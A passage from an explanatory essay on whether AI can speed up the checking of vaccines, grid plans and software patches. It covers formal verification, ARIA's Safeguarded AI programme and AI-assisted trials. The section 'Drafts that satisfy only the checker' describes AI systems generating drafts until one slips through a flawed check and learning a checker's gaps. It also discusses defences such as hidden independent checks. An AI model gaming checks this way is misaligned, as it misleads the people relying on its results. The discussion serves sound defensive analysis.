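The DRC could also have learned something from the 50,000 doses by choosing at random which clinics got them first, then comparing infections among staff at the earlier and later clinics. Governments could have done the same with spare COVID-19 vaccine doses in 2020. Clinics in the worst-hit areas might have had to go first regardless, and there may have been too few infections for a clear answer. But the comparison could have started on 27 August, eight weeks before Tumaini enrolled anyone.

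## Whether AI can shorten the checking

Preparing and checking Oxford's Ebola vaccine took nearly all of the 197 days before it entered an efficacy trial. AI systems have already reduced this kind of work in software, where they can often prove a short program correct within minutes. Researchers disagree about how much of that speed will carry over to power grids, vaccines and other parts of the physical world.

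### A model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a detailed plan for extending proofs beyond software. The plan is meant to prevent powerful AI systems from doing harm, but its method would suit any countermeasure that an AI system drafts. Engineers build a world model, which is a mathematical description of how an action changes the world, and then specify which effects are acceptable. A program called a verifier checks the draft against both the model and the specification, and produces either a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

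For a plan to reconnect power lines, the world model would describe the grid and its relays, and the specification might require that no power plant disconnects. The method works only if the model is accurate enough, the specification captures what people want, and somebody can find the proof in time.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, focus on finding the proof, which they expect AI to become very good at. The search is huge because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but dividing a proof into separate parts makes the search much smaller. A proof that depends on 40 yes-or-no choices has about a trillion candidates, while two separate halves with 20 choices each have about two million in total. Checking a finished proof is much easier. One widely used checker is 300 lines long, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length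 of the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the program and the proof, but not the checker, and they want people to stay in charge of the specification.

They were largely right about the search, at least for short programs. Their further claim, that proof is the only path to safety, is weaker. They cite a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, which shows that any statement true in every situation permitted by a set of rules can be proved from those rules. If a safety property can't be proved, some permitted situation must violate it, and a capable attacker may find that situation. This is a good argument about a computer, whose rules engineers know exactly. But descriptions of a power grid are imprecise, so the violation may exist only in the description and not in the grid itself. Nobody has a complete enough description of a new vaccine to start a proof, so the lack of one isn't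 evidence about whether the vaccine is safe.

### Proofs about the physical world

Andrew Dickson makes this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof applies to symbols, so it can guarantee something about the world only if the symbols match the world closely. One of his examples is the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check its software for internal faults, but the tool proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20 per cent of the risk. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

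Biology is much harder to model than a landing. In 2022, researchers simulated a very simple cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life, which Dickson describes as close to the limit at the time. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating each of them for a year at the same level of detail would take about a billion billion times as much computing, even if human cells were as simple as that one. Researchers would also need to measure the body's starting state, and by 2024 a multi-year Google project had mapped only a millionth of a human brain. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another sceptic, says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proposals to prove DNA harmless would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

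These figures rule out a guarantee based on simulating the whole body, but a useful prediction can need much less. Without any cell simulation, Moderna's efficacy trial found a relationship between antibody levels and protection that later helped regulators judge new versions of the vaccine. Dalrymple and colleagues also explicitly accept an upper limit on the probability of harm, rather than the failure rates of zero that Dickson says his opponents hope to prove.

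They also have a direct answer to the complaint that models are wrong, which is to include the error in the calculation. If the model goes wrong with a probability of at most *ε* in each step, a plan that someone has proved safe in the model for *n* steps stays safe in reality with a probability of at least

*(1 − ε)ⁿ*

Suppose a grid model has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of going wrong in any one minute:

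| How long the plan must stay safe | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 1 day | 24% |

The guarantee is strong for ten minutes but almost useless for a day. That suits an emergency, when a switching plan or a quarantine may only need to last until something better is ready. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an action for a limited time and then checking it again, while watching for signs that the model is wrong and keeping a simple backup system ready to take over.

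But using the formula requires knowing *ε*. In the Spanish blackout, the investigators' static models reproduced only a small part of the voltage rise near Granada. An engineer who had estimated the error from ordinary days would have put it far too low, and the formula would have produced a falsely reassuring percentage. Dalrymple and colleagues add that any other way of judging safety also relies on beliefs about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, but writing them down doesn't make them accurate.

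### When a narrow property is enough

In a comment published with Dickson's essay, a reader objects that Dickson attacks a much bigger claim than his opponents need. It may be enough to prove that a machine for making DNA cannot produce certain listed pathogens, without proving that a DNA sequence is harmless to every human body. The machine would compare the DNA letters in each order with the list, which requires no simulated patients. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves give the example of such a machine.

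The reply is convincing for that kind of property. It also applies to the defences that already work quickly, such as Vigilante's replay and the checks on blocking rules, because each tests one precise claim. But the proof covers only the pathogens on the list.

Vaccines also have narrow properties that a computer can check. It can confirm almost instantly that a vaccine's genetic sequence encodes the intended protein, and could probably prove that the software controlling a filling machine never exceeds the set dose. These checks prevent mistakes, but they would have taken very little off the 340 days that Moderna's vaccine spent in production, testing and review. The remaining question was whether the protein protects people, which can't be stated precisely enough for a computer to settle.

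Dickson raises another problem that affects even narrow proofs. Someone who receives a machine with a proof can check the proof, but also has to know that the machine matches it, with no hidden changes or manufacturing faults. That takes physical inspection, perhaps repeatedly. The problem is much smaller for software, because a computer can compare the program it is about to run with the one in the proof.

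### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain has been testing the optimists' plan since 2024. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, is spending £59 million on a programme that Dalrymple led at first. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the original aim as using AI in physical systems with quantitative guarantees of safety. Energy grids and supply chains were among the possible uses.

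In late 2025, ARIA cancelled a plan to fund a dedicated team to develop AI for this work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, so AI companies would probably develop the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved £18 million from that plan into tools for writing and checking proofs. It later dropped its second call for physical applications and chose cybersecurity as the main test. It is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million.

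Dalrymple's reasons for the change were that AI had made cyberattacks more urgent and that results come faster in information technology, so the change doesn't show that Dickson was right. But it means the programme has yet to show a large time saving in a physical system. The physical projects from the first round are continuing, and one team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built models of their work.

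Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, but the programme ends in 2027, which leaves little time. Her aim for scientific models, including models of epidemics, is more modest. In *Safeguarded AI*, she says that verification may have to check these models for consistency instead of correctness. A computer could then confirm that the parts of an epidemic model fit together, but the model could still be wrong about the epidemic. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also notes that reliable simplified models of physical laws are still hard to construct.

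### Better drugs and shorter trials

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei argues that AI could shorten medical trials by designing much better drugs. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has an interest in the answer. He says trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect the benefit. Much better drugs could be tested in smaller and shorter trials. He accepts that cells and animals "run at a fixed speed" and that some experiments have to follow one another.

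The figures from Moderna's vaccine trial support him. Moderna planned for 151 cases because it assumed an efficacy of 60 per cent. If it could have counted on 95 per cent, about 15 cases would have given it a similar chance of showing that efficacy was above 30 per cent. At the infection risk it had assumed, collecting those cases would have taken about 23 days instead of 175. Ring trials also need far fewer rings when the vaccine is very effective.

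Researchers rarely know beforehand how well a vaccine works. A better vaccine can still shorten a trial, because researchers can check the data at intervals and stop early if the effect is large.

AI can't shorten the time it takes for immunity to develop or side effects to appear. Amodei suggests that regulators should arguably have approved the COVID-19 vaccines in about two months instead of nine. Nine months is roughly the time from the first volunteer's dose of Moderna's vaccine to its US authorisation. Two months after that dose, the efficacy trial had not begun, and the first volunteers were only about a month past their second injection. Approval then would have rested on antibody levels and data from very few people, the kind of evidence that later proved misleading for CureVac's vaccine.

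An efficacy result within two months would have been just possible if 30,000 people had joined on the first day and infections had been as common as they were that autumn. Under those conditions, 15 cases would have taken about six days to collect once counting began. But thousands of people would have received a dose that nobody had tried before, and the FDA's rule on safety data would still have delayed authorisation by about another month. Amodei's claim is therefore partly an argument for accepting less evidence on safety. That is defensible in a deadly pandemic, but people would still have to decide how much safety evidence to require, however intelligent the AI.

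Asimov Press's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, a reply to similar remarks Amodei made in an interview, distinguishes a trial's chance of success from how quickly it can be organised and run. Testing even a brilliant drug requires hospitals, volunteers and money. Ervebo's trial against Bundibugyo, for instance, opened late partly because it lacked a sponsor. AI could help organise trials by drafting protocols and matching patients to them, but it can't take legal responsibility for a trial or make a region safe for health workers.

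Asimov Press also points out that the problem is circular, because AI needs rich data from people to learn which drugs will work, and much of that data comes from early human trials. AI may therefore help most with diseases that researchers have already studied closely. Very little such data existed for a rare virus like Bundibugyo.

Amodei expects AI to get round some of these limits over time by running many experiments in parallel and building better laboratory models of human biology. Suppose each candidate vaccine has a one in three chance of working. Testing six at once gives a 91 per cent chance that at least one works. If better predictions raised each candidate's chance to two in three, testing only two would give an 89 per cent chance. That would avoid four trials and the need for tens of thousands of volunteers, but the two remaining trials would take as long as before unless the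 vaccines were also more effective.

### Predicting the result by computer

Simulations already predict some results in people well. In 2017, researchers in Oxford simulated the effects of 62 drugs on human heart cells and identified those that cause dangerous heart rhythms with 89 per cent accuracy, better than the animal tests they used for comparison. The following year, researchers at the FDA simulated nearly 3,000 patients to compare two ways of X-raying the breast. The newer method performed better, as it had in a trial with real women. Both teams simulated physical processes that scientists understand well, such as electric currents in cells and X-rays passing through tissue.

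Immune responses have been much harder to predict. In a 2020 study, teams of researchers used their own software to predict which fragments of tumour proteins a patient's immune cells would recognise. Of the 608 fragments tested in the laboratory, the immune cells recognised 37, or 6 per cent. AI models have improved a great deal since then, but researchers still have to check each prediction against measurements from people.

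Animal tests are also an imperfect standard. In London in 2006, six volunteers became critically ill within hours of receiving an antibody that monkeys had tolerated at far higher doses. An imperfect computed prediction can therefore be worth using if it is better than the animal test it replaces.

Whether a prediction is good enough depends on the decision. Suppose 1 in 20 candidates is toxic, and a program misjudges 11 per cent of the toxic candidates and 11 per cent of the safe ones. About 1 in 150 of the candidates it clears will be toxic. Its predictions would be very useful for choosing what to test next, but a poor basis for giving a product to millions of healthy people without a trial.

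Regulators set similar limits on what computer models can replace. Under international guidelines, companies can use two different kinds of computer prediction, instead of a laboratory test, to judge whether a drug impurity is likely to damage DNA. In 2008, the FDA accepted a simulator of people with diabetes as a substitute for animal tests of the software that controls insulin pumps, though companies still had to test the pumps on patients. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed alternatives to animal tests before a first human trial, and in April 2025 the FDA announced plans to replace many animal tests of antibody drugs with computer models and laboratory-grown human tissue.

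These changes mainly shorten the time before the first human dose, which was less than a fifth of the wait for Moderna's vaccine.

The FDA's "animal rule", in force since 2002, also allows evidence from animals to replace a human efficacy trial when such a trial would be unethical or impractical, as with anthrax. The company must still show that the product is safe in people, and the animals' response must be likely to predict the human response. A manufacturer could do most of this work before an outbreak. For a virus like Sudan virus, whose outbreaks usually end before a trial can give an answer, that would save far more time than using a faster computer during the outbreak.

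### Drafts that satisfy only the checker

Faster drafting and checking also create a danger, because an AI system that tries many drafts and submits whichever one passes may exploit a gap in the check. Dalrymple and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, antibody levels may indicate how well ordinary vaccines protect, but be a poor guide for a vaccine that an AI system designed to maximise them.

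An AI system doesn't need to intend any deception for this to happen. Suppose a check passes every good draft and wrongly passes 1 per cent of bad ones, and the system keeps trying until a draft passes:

| Share of drafts that are good | Share of passing drafts that are bad |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |

The check is equally accurate in all three rows, but a pass becomes unreliable when the problem is hard, because the system produces so many bad drafts that those passed by mistake outnumber the good ones. A new kind of attack is likely to be a hard problem, and a system that can test thousands of drafts in a minute will quickly find bad ones that pass. The figures are worse if developers also train the system on which drafts passed, since it can learn where the check has gaps.

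In his interview for ARIA, Dalrymple says that AI systems find it harder to cheat a small, trusted proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. Repeated attempts can then get a bad draft through only by exploiting a mistake in the specification. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Such a mistake can look ordinary. The usual check on the Granada transformer covered only its 400 kV side, so a system rewarded for passing that check could have produced plans that overloaded the other side.

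If a second, independent check that the drafting system never sees also passes 1 per cent of bad drafts, adding it cuts the share in the last row of the table from 91 to about 9 per cent. The team has to keep the results of this check from the drafting system, or the system will start adapting to it too. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend specifications that a draft can satisfy completely. A system told to "keep the voltage below this limit" has no reason to go on searching once it has a safe plan, while one told to "make the voltage as stable as possible" is rewarded for ever stranger solutions. AI can also help people write the specification, for example by finding cases in which two versions give different answers.

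### When attackers have the same tools

Attackers can use AI too, and they have less to check. An exploit that fails nine times out of ten may still be good enough, and its author doesn't care what else it breaks. Attackers can also prepare for months before defenders see the first sign of an attack.

Suppose AI makes all computing work on both sides ten times faster. An attacker who needed 30 minutes to turn a patch into an exploit now needs three, and the two-hour check of the patch takes 12 minutes. If attackers learn of the flaw only from the patch, they gain 27 minutes, and the faster check barely helps users, since the flaw was secret while the vendor was checking. If attackers were already using the flaw, the faster check protects every user 108 minutes sooner. In both cases, users still take weeks to install the patch, so faster installation would help much more.

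Defenders can gain more by using the same tools before an attack, since they have the source code and can look for flaws before they release a program. A correct proof that a program lacks a certain flaw also still holds as attackers improve, because, as Tegmark and Omohundro put it, no AI "can do what is provably impossible". Attackers may have the advantage for some years against older programs without such proofs, since they need only one flaw and the owners have to find and fix them all.

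In a natural outbreak, no opponent is using AI. Infections double at a rate set by biology and human contact, so every day that AI saves in design, paperwork or data analysis clearly helps the defenders, even if people must still wait weeks for immunity. An attacker who released a pathogen deliberately could have spent a long time choosing one for which no vaccine exists. Defenders would then face the same fixed delays as in 2020, and a machine programmed not to make listed pathogens would have helped only if that pathogen was on the list.
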